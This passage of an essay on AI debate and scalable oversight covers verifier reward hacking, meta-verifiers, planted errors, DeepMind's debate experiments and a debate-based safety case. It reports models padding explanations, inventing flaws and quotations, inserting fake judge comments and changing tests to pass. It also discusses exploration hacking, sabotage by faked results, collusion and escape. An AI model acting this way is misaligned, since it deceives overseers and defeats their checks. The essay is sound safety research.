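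Rewarding only the result can still improve some of the steps that lead to it. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge other systems' work and rewarded only the final judgment. The models also got better at locating the first error, by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on tasks for AI agents. The gains were larger and more consistent in mathematics, where a model usually has to check each step to judge the answer. An agent may instead fail because of something it didn't do, so there may be no wrong step to find.

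Models can also learn to exploit rewards for individual steps. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained models to explain why a computer system had allowed or blocked a request. The system had only 124,416 possible situations, so the researchers could calculate exactly which facts mattered. Checking the decision alone was no better than chance at telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. When trained on a lenient check of the reasons, which tested only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three mattered. Its score on the lenient check reached 0.94, while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.87.

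The lenient check did some harm in all ten repeat experiments, though the amount varied. A judge who scores steps therefore has to notice irrelevant statements as well as false ones. In the museum debate, a check that only tests whether Alice's statements are true would pass the May figures.

### Checking the critic

Critics need the same scrutiny, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They trained a model to grade mathematical proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded it for matching human experts' grades. The model could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade, even if it justified that grade with a flaw it had made up.

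They therefore trained a second model, the **meta-verifier**, to check whether the flaws that the grader reported were real and justified the grade. They multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the grader's reports, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades stayed equally accurate. Some of this increase could come from reports that earn higher scores from the meta-verifier without being better.

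Unlike a critic in a zero-sum debate, this grader gains nothing when a sound proof fails. The meta-verifier's job is also easier than the grader's, because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one.

Shao and colleagues then used the grader to train a model that writes proofs and grades its own work. The quality of the proof determines 76% of the reward, and the accuracy and support of the self-assessment determine the other 24%. The table shows the rewards when the self-assessment is otherwise well written.

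| Proof | Grader's mark | Model's own mark | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Flawed | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Flawed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flawed, but the grader misses it | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Flawed, but the grader misses it | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The model's reward is 0.24 higher for admitting a mistake than for hiding it if the grader finds the mistake, and 0.24 lower if the grader doesn't. If the model can't predict which will happen, admitting mistakes gives a higher reward on average only when the grader catches more than half of the mistakes that the model has detected. In practice, the model usually identified real flaws in its proofs of problems that it couldn't fully solve.

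*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) continued this approach, using a meta-verifier to train its grader and accepting a proof only if the grader passed it all eight times. Repeated checks help catch flaws that the grader sometimes misses, but not flaws that it always misses. If each check has a 30% chance of catching a subtle flaw, eight independent checks would catch it 94% of the time. But if each check also wrongly rejects 5% of sound proofs, eight checks would reject 34% of them.

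### Practice on planted errors

Even if honesty earns a strictly higher reward in every situation, a debater may never learn how to behave in situations that don't come up. Demski's rule makes this problem worse, because good debaters concede early and get little practice at the later stages of a debate. Planting errors in some training debates can make up for this.

Suppose the trainer in the museum game sometimes replaces Alice's opening with one chosen at random from the three possible openings. Bob then has to reply as well as he can to each of them. The table counts the pure equilibria with and without these random openings. The transcripts come from debates that Alice opens herself.

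| Rules | Equilibria | With an honest transcript | Honest everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original scoring | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Original scoring, planted openings | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Demski's scoring | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Demski's scoring, planted openings | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Planting errors under the original scoring teaches Bob to refute wrong answers, but he can still attack right ones without penalty. Demski's scoring stops these false attacks, but under it he can still forget how to refute wrong answers. With both changes, the only equilibrium is honest everywhere.

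The trainer also knows where a planted error is, and can therefore reward Bob for naming the actual mistake even if the judge couldn't have found it. The trainer should include sound arguments too, so that Bob doesn't learn to object to everything.

The evidence for this method comes from related tasks. In Go, training KataGo from positions where an attack was already under way protected it from that attack but not from new versions. Uesato and colleagues concentrated their step labels on problems that their model usually got wrong, and the resulting reward model worked well. Shao and colleagues kept retraining their grader on new proofs with flaws that a single check might miss. In these two projects, the models made the errors themselves, so the errors were realistic but would become rarer as the models improved.

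Researchers also use planted errors to test judges. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, took correct sequences of actions and made changes known to either keep them correct or make them wrong, then checked whether its automatic judge could tell the difference. Such tests cover only the errors someone thought to plant. When the researchers trained an agent using an early version of this judge, the agent learned to get wrong answers approved by filling them with complicated code.

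### What the judge has to detect

Each remedy restricts some of the freedom that the original rules left debaters in choosing winning arguments, losing replies and off-path plans. Each also requires the judge to have a different ability.

| Remedy | Freedom it removes | What the judge must be able to detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demski's scoring | The loser's false attacks, and the winner's misleading arguments if the opponent can expose them | Whether a reply really defeats the previous argument |
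| Ceding or challenging objections | Some of the winner's freedom to defend bad supporting points | Whether a single objection is right |
| Rewarding steps | The winner's use of false or irrelevant steps | Whether each step is true and relevant |
| Checking the critic's objections | The loser's false attacks | Whether a reported flaw is real |
| Planted errors | Bad replies to rare mistakes, if they resemble the planted ones | Whether the critic has named the planted error, which the trainer already knows |

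None of these remedies stops the winner from choosing among several honest arguments. Suppose the museum had stayed open throughout May 2024, so that the May figures were fair evidence of growth. Alice could cite them to make the advertising campaign look good, and a judge who checked every statement would find nothing wrong. The museum could require her to cite the yearly totals whenever they settle the question. But someone would have to write that rule in advance, which is much harder for an open-ended research question than for ticket sales.

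## When right answers are enough and when honest conduct is needed

How much honesty a developer needs from a model depends on what people will rely on after training. A museum that only wants to know whether ticket sales rose can ignore almost everything Bob says, but not if it later puts the same model in charge of its budget.

| Use of the trained system | What people rely on | What a guarantee has to cover |
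| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep Alice's first answer and discard the rest | Her answer | Right answers to the questions people will ask |
| Use verdicts to reward another model | The verdict | Right verdicts, including on answers that the other model learns to give |
| Let people read the debates | Every statement | Honest transcripts |
| Let the trained debater act as an agent | Every action | Good behavior in any situation the agent might meet |

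### Keeping only the first answer

Irving and colleagues had this use in mind in 2018, and Google DeepMind's debate team is working towards it. In the post that accompanied their paper, Kenton and colleagues say they would deploy only Alice's first response. They compare Bob to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who argues against Alice's solution as strongly as possible, whether or not it is right. They write that the protocol would still be working correctly even if Bob lied.

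The developer needs a guarantee about Alice's answers here, like the 1 − 5ε theorem for prover-estimator debate. A guarantee about verdicts isn't enough, because a verdict can be right even when the answer is wrong.

A guarantee that all of Alice's answers are right is already partly about her behavior, because her answer is the first move of her strategy in every debate. The theorem doesn't establish what she would say after that, but in this use nobody hears her later moves.

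The answer may come with reasoning, though. In DeepMind's experiment, Alice wrote a full solution and the judge ruled only on its final answer. Kenton and colleagues point out that a model could reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. A student who learns from the solution therefore relies on steps that the judge didn't rule on. Ruling only on the final answer also makes judging harder, because a judge who finds a bad step still has to decide whether the answer is wrong, and may have to solve the problem to do so.

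A question unlike any in training is also off the path. If the museum trained Alice on ticket sales and then asks her what a new roof will cost, a theorem about her average accuracy on the training questions doesn't cover her answer.

### Using verdicts as rewards

Suppose the museum trains a third model, Carol, to write its annual reports. Alice and Bob debate each report, and the verdict determines Carol's reward. Nobody reads the debates, so a false statement in a debate matters only if it changes the verdict.

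Even wrong verdicts may do little harm. Suppose Bob's false objections lead the judge to reject 40% of accurate reports, and the judge also accepts 20% of inaccurate ones. Carol's chance of a reward is then 60% if her report is accurate and 20% if it isn't, so she still has a good reason to be accurate. Something similar happened when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge and prompted both players to mislead. Later in training, Bob invented arithmetic errors and the judge believed him, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob.

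Errors that Carol can find are much more dangerous. If the judge wrongly accepts one rare kind of false report, Carol can learn to write only that kind and collect the full reward every time. The verdicts therefore have to be right on any report Carol might learn to write, including reports unlike any that Bob saw in his training. A guarantee that covers only the equilibrium path of Alice and Bob's original game is too weak, because Bob's strategy also has to be good off that path, at least where his reply affects the verdict.

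Keeping the critic fixed probably won't work. In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, training against a frozen critic did no better than training with no critic, and the team concluded that the critic has to keep learning alongside the model it critiques. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model under strong training pressure will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent.

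Elasky and colleagues measured how good such verdicts are before anyone trains on them. For the three pairs of models that benefited from debate, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points when a critic was added. But no model was optimized to exploit these judges, so the verdicts might get worse once training starts.

### Reading the transcripts

People might also read debates to learn about the subject. A museum director who reads that sales doubled in May might pay for another advertising campaign. The verdict that yearly sales rose is still right, but it doesn't show whether the campaign worked. Readers like this need both debaters to be honest, including the loser.

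DeepMind's experiment shows that a transcript can be far from honest. With the standard judge, Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether numbers had to be real or could be complex. He often conceded early in training but rarely later. With the weakened judge, he routinely made up quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. When Kenton and colleagues let Alice reply, she used bold type, capital letters and accusations of her own.

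Software can block some of these lies. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about experiments with human debaters, Julian Michael describes a rule that let debaters show the judge certified quotations from a story the judge hadn't read. The same rule would stop Bob from making up quotations, although he could still take real ones out of context.

Judges in those experiments were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, and better at estimating how likely they were to be right. So a transcript can help readers even when one side is defending a wrong answer. But these judges had one question to settle and knew that the two sides disagreed, whereas the director who picks up a claim about May in passing isn't comparing it with anything.

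### Acting without an opponent

In a debate, Bob can object to Alice's claim before the judge rules on it. When an agent deletes a file or sends a payment, an objection may come too late, or there may be nobody to make one. An agent's mistakes also take it into situations that its training never covered. Its whole strategy therefore matters, including the parts that debate never tested.

Right answers don't automatically lead to good actions either. Michael disagrees with people who argue that a truthful AI system would solve the alignment problem because we could ask it what to do. The disagreement is because there is a gap between what people say and what they want, and a judge who sees only the instructions can't detect it. There is another gap between what people want now and what they would want after more thought. If the museum's director asks an agent to sell more tickets in May, the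 agent could follow the instruction without lying by cutting the price to $1.

Developers may not need a full guarantee that an agent will behave well if its mistakes do little harm and are quick to correct. The most detailed argument of this kind is a safety case.

### The 2025 safety case

In a safety case, a developer uses evidence to argue step by step that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The main concern is that the agent might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results.

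The agent works in a data center with no outside connection. Researchers send it a question, and it runs for a fixed time, such as 12 hours, before returning something like a research paper. The company then resets the data center. Another copy of the system, which advises researchers but can't run code, would need its own version of the argument.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so their honesty claim only limits how often the system is wrong. It doesn't cover whether the system believes what it says, or how it argues. When they describe the debate game, they do ask for both debaters to be honest in equilibrium, but by this they mean that no dishonest answer would earn more. The museum game passes that test because Bob's false accusations earn exactly as much as his honest replies, yet 12 of its 16 equilibria have misleading transcripts.

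The safety case consists of four claims.

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In every such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

In a global equilibrium, neither debater could do much better with any other strategy, including one very different from its own. Training may stop improving before the debaters reach one. Buhl and colleagues worry most about **exploration hacking**, in which a model avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce it. Bob might know an excellent counterargument but never use it because he doesn't want people to learn it.

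The developer therefore needs an **exploration guarantee**, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward. One proposal is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues also suggest comparing the model with the best of many attempts by a trusted model, or checking the first model's internals for signs of missed strategies. They say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

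Training can also fail for more ordinary reasons, as it did for Guan and Hou. The other three claims are of little use if training never finds the equilibrium. This is a reason to put learning at the center of research on scalable oversight, as Lechner and colleagues argue.

Nobody can check most of the answers directly, so the argument that debate makes few errors in equilibrium relies on an imaginary process, M. M would write out every argument and counterargument and ask a simulated human judge about every branch. If debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and M's answers are mostly true even after small disturbances, then debate's answers are mostly true too.

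Buhl and colleagues were counting on prover-estimator debate, then unpublished, to establish the link between debate and M. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later proved a theorem that establishes much of this link for stable arguments. The theorem doesn't show that M finds the truth. Some truths, such as which research project is most promising, may depend on experience that nobody can turn into a step-by-step argument. A debater could also use a word in different senses in different branches, and a judge who sees only one branch wouldn't notice.

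M also needs good human judgments. Random mistakes should average out during training, but shared biases won't. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to establish.

To prevent drift during deployment, the company puts every answer and action through a debate and retrains the model at regular intervals. If a new kind of task makes the model less accurate, the debates penalize its mistakes and its accuracy should recover.

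Buhl and colleagues argue that a few errors won't cause a disaster. They treat each remaining error as if a hostile system had chosen it to do as much harm as possible. Even then, they argue, effective sabotage would take at least Z bad actions, more than the agent can fit into one run. The agent's finished paper also has to survive several debates led by a separately trained checker.

### What low stakes means

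Buhl and colleagues take their definition of low stakes from Paul Christiano. Let ρ be the most harm a single decision can do, and k the number of decisions before the next retraining. A setting is low-stakes if ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake. For example, if each decision can waste at most $50 and the company retrains after every 200 decisions, a sudden failure costs at most $10,000 before the company can start to correct it.

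Over T decisions, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most proportional to

ρk√T + ρε′T

The first term is the cost of adapting to new situations. It grows more slowly than T, so its average per decision falls towards zero. The second term is the cost of mistakes that remain in equilibrium, and its average never falls. With ρ = $50 and ε′ = 1%, that average is 50 cents per decision. Retraining can't remove this cost because the retraining uses the same debates and judges.

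The error rate is also only an average. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, the agent makes a bad one 0.1% of the time, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. The average run then has one bad action. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same run is about one in nine million. But an agent with the same error rate could behave perfectly in nine runs out of ten and take ten bad actions in the other, sabotaging 10% of its runs.

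So the fourth claim needs to establish how the agent's errors are distributed, because a limit on the average error doesn't determine that aspect of its behavior. Frequent retraining would break up a cluster of errors, but only if the debates detect them. Resetting the data center stops one run from leaving messages for the next, but the agent in this example doesn't need messages, because it could pick the bad runs at random. Buhl and colleagues recognize that runs might coordinate without communicating, because the same system is behind all of them.

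### What stands in for honest conduct

A guarantee about the agent's whole strategy would cover moves it avoided in training, situations it hasn't met and opportunities to do serious harm. The safety case handles these with an exploration guarantee, continued training and low stakes, respectively.

These substitutes are weaker. An exploration guarantee only concerns reward. If Alice always answers correctly, a Bob who would agree with a wrong answer loses no reward, so he still meets the guarantee. Continued training would have to correct him after Alice starts making mistakes, and low stakes would have to limit the damage in the meantime.

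Statements that are true but misleading are also a problem for the safety case. If the checker debates whether a paper contains any untrue claims, a paper full of selective comparisons could pass. Buhl and colleagues suggest also debating the agent's individual actions while it prepares the paper, which would help if the deception happened in a visible step. They acknowledge that this might still miss many small choices that are each harmless but harmful together.

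If a single action could be disastrous, the last two claims fail. The company can't wait for the harm and then retrain, so it needs to know how the agent will behave the first time it could cause that harm. Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the method by debating proposed actions before the agent takes them. They also suggest that proof of a low error rate should make us much more confident that a system is close to fully aligned. In the museum game, though, all 16 equilibria have a zero error rate for answers, and Bob would agree with a wrong answer in half of them. The extra confidence would have to come from something other than the error rate, such as a tendency for training to find simple and honest strategies.

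Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong safety case this way with current techniques. They present the sketch mainly as a way to find out which research is missing.

### Objections and replies

When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) posted the safety case on a forum, one commenter argued that the exploration guarantee contains most of the alignment problem. Suppose a model knows a password that people could check but never guess. To show that the model isn't giving up reward by withholding the password, the developer needs a way to make the model reveal it. A method that could extract everything a model knows that people can verify would be almost as good as an aligned model. The commenter also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, which would make it hard to tell when they are good enough.

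This is a strong objection to using debate as a guarantee for systems of any capability. It is weaker against the sketch, which is limited to slightly superhuman systems, and the commenter agreed that partial solutions seem feasible at some capability levels.

Another commenter doubted that two superhuman debaters would tell the truth, expecting a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" instead, and thought the systems would eventually persuade someone to let them out. Marie Buhl, replying as Marie_DB, agreed that the low-stakes claim is the weakest part of the sketch, because the company might not keep to the planned precautions. Buhl was also unsure whether debaters would become honest, but thought it would help to break arguments into parts, since a debater could then lose over a single inconsistency. However, the paper acknowledges that prover-estimator debate doesn't catch a debater who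 uses the same word in different senses in different subclaims.

A third commenter compared the debaters and the judge to prisoners who would do better to cooperate and escape than to play the game. Buhl answered that a debater who stays silent about a flaw misses the reward for pointing it out, so an exploration guarantee would be evidence against this kind of collusion. This is a good answer if the guarantee exists. The sketch addresses collusion with the judge less well, though Buhl thought a judge model might be too weak to take part.

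Wei Dai raised a different problem. Debaters could lead human judges to questions that no one has thought about before. People handle such questions through slow philosophical reflection, and they can get stuck on bad ideas. Geoffrey Irving replied that a protocol could decline to answer when a debate strays too far from what people judge well. Engineers can rely on Newtonian physics, even though it is wrong in extreme conditions, because they know roughly where it fails. Dai answered that nobody can say where our philosophical theories fail, and that an adversary would take advantage of this. Irving accepted the drawback that the AI systems would know things that people couldn't safely use.

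### The best case for guaranteeing outcomes

A major advantage of outcome guarantees is that researchers know how to prove them. All the debate theorems so far are about answers or verdicts. To state one, we need to know which answers are right and what each player gets for winning or losing. A guarantee of honesty would also need a definition of what a language model believes and a way to tell a lie from a mistake. Buhl and colleagues similarly consider scheming hard to define. They argue that if the reward is mostly trustworthy, it is enough to show that the model earns nearly as much of it as it could.

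Outcome guarantees also don't restrict how the debaters argue. A critic that is 80% sure a solution is right may still have found a real flaw, and a rule against raising objections it doesn't believe could keep it from pointing out that flaw. Kenton and colleagues want Alice's solution to face the strongest criticism available because people will use the solution, not the criticism.

Courts also get useful verdicts from people who are paid to take sides, and we don't ask whether a defense attorney privately believes the client. But courts combine partisan argument with rules of conduct, and they punish violations even if the verdict was right. A lawyer who knowingly presents false evidence can lose the right to practice, and a witness who lies under oath can go to prison. Michael suggested something similar for AI debate, in which the judge would accept arguments only from debaters who are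 clearly working in good faith, and the opponent would help enforce this.

Discarding Bob's statements also doesn't discard what the model learned from making them, which matters when one model plays both roles.

### The best case for guaranteeing conduct

Training may instill habits that carry over to other settings. This risk is Kenton and colleagues' main reason for using debate. In their example, a coding agent finds that it can earn a reward by changing the tests its program is supposed to pass. If training rewards this often enough, the agent may come to act as though the ends justify the means. A critic could catch the trick before it earned a reward.

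Evidence that such habits spread comes from outside debate. Kenton and colleagues note that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) observed that reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the reward, can lead to broader misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that reward hacking causes some misaligned behavior. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking in programming tasks and compared it with a version not trained on them, testing for deception about tools, sabotage of oversight and made-up facts. None of these is a way to cheat on a programming task.

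When DeepMind trained Alice without a critic, she learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained them when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. When trained with a critic, she didn't do this, but she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. So debate probably prevented some bad habits in Alice, but it taught Bob to quibble and, with a weak judge, to make things up.

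A model that learns to bluff in a game that allows bluffing may generalize differently from one that learns to break rules. Actors and poker players manage this distinction well. It only partly excuses Bob in DeepMind's experiment, though. The rules let him argue for a side, but the default prompt also told him to be an "Honest Broker", to confirm correct solutions and to criticize only important flaws. Training rewarded him for attacking anyway, so in effect he learned to ignore an instruction to be fair. He ended up behaving just as he did under a prompt that asked for the strongest possible case against Alice.

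A developer who wants to keep only Alice could train Bob as a separate model and delete him afterwards. Separate models would take twice as much memory, according to Kenton and colleagues, but that may be worth it to keep Bob's habits out of the deployed system. Deleting Bob wouldn't remove any bad habits that Alice picked up from her own rebuttals.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment on whether debate training makes a model more or less honest outside debate. Kenton and colleagues leave the effects on deception and scheming to future work. Researchers could test this directly by training three copies of one model, the first by debate with shared weights, the second by debate with a separate critic, and the third on known answers. They would then give all three the same tasks, such as reporting on their own failed work, with no opponent or judge, and count how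 often each lied.
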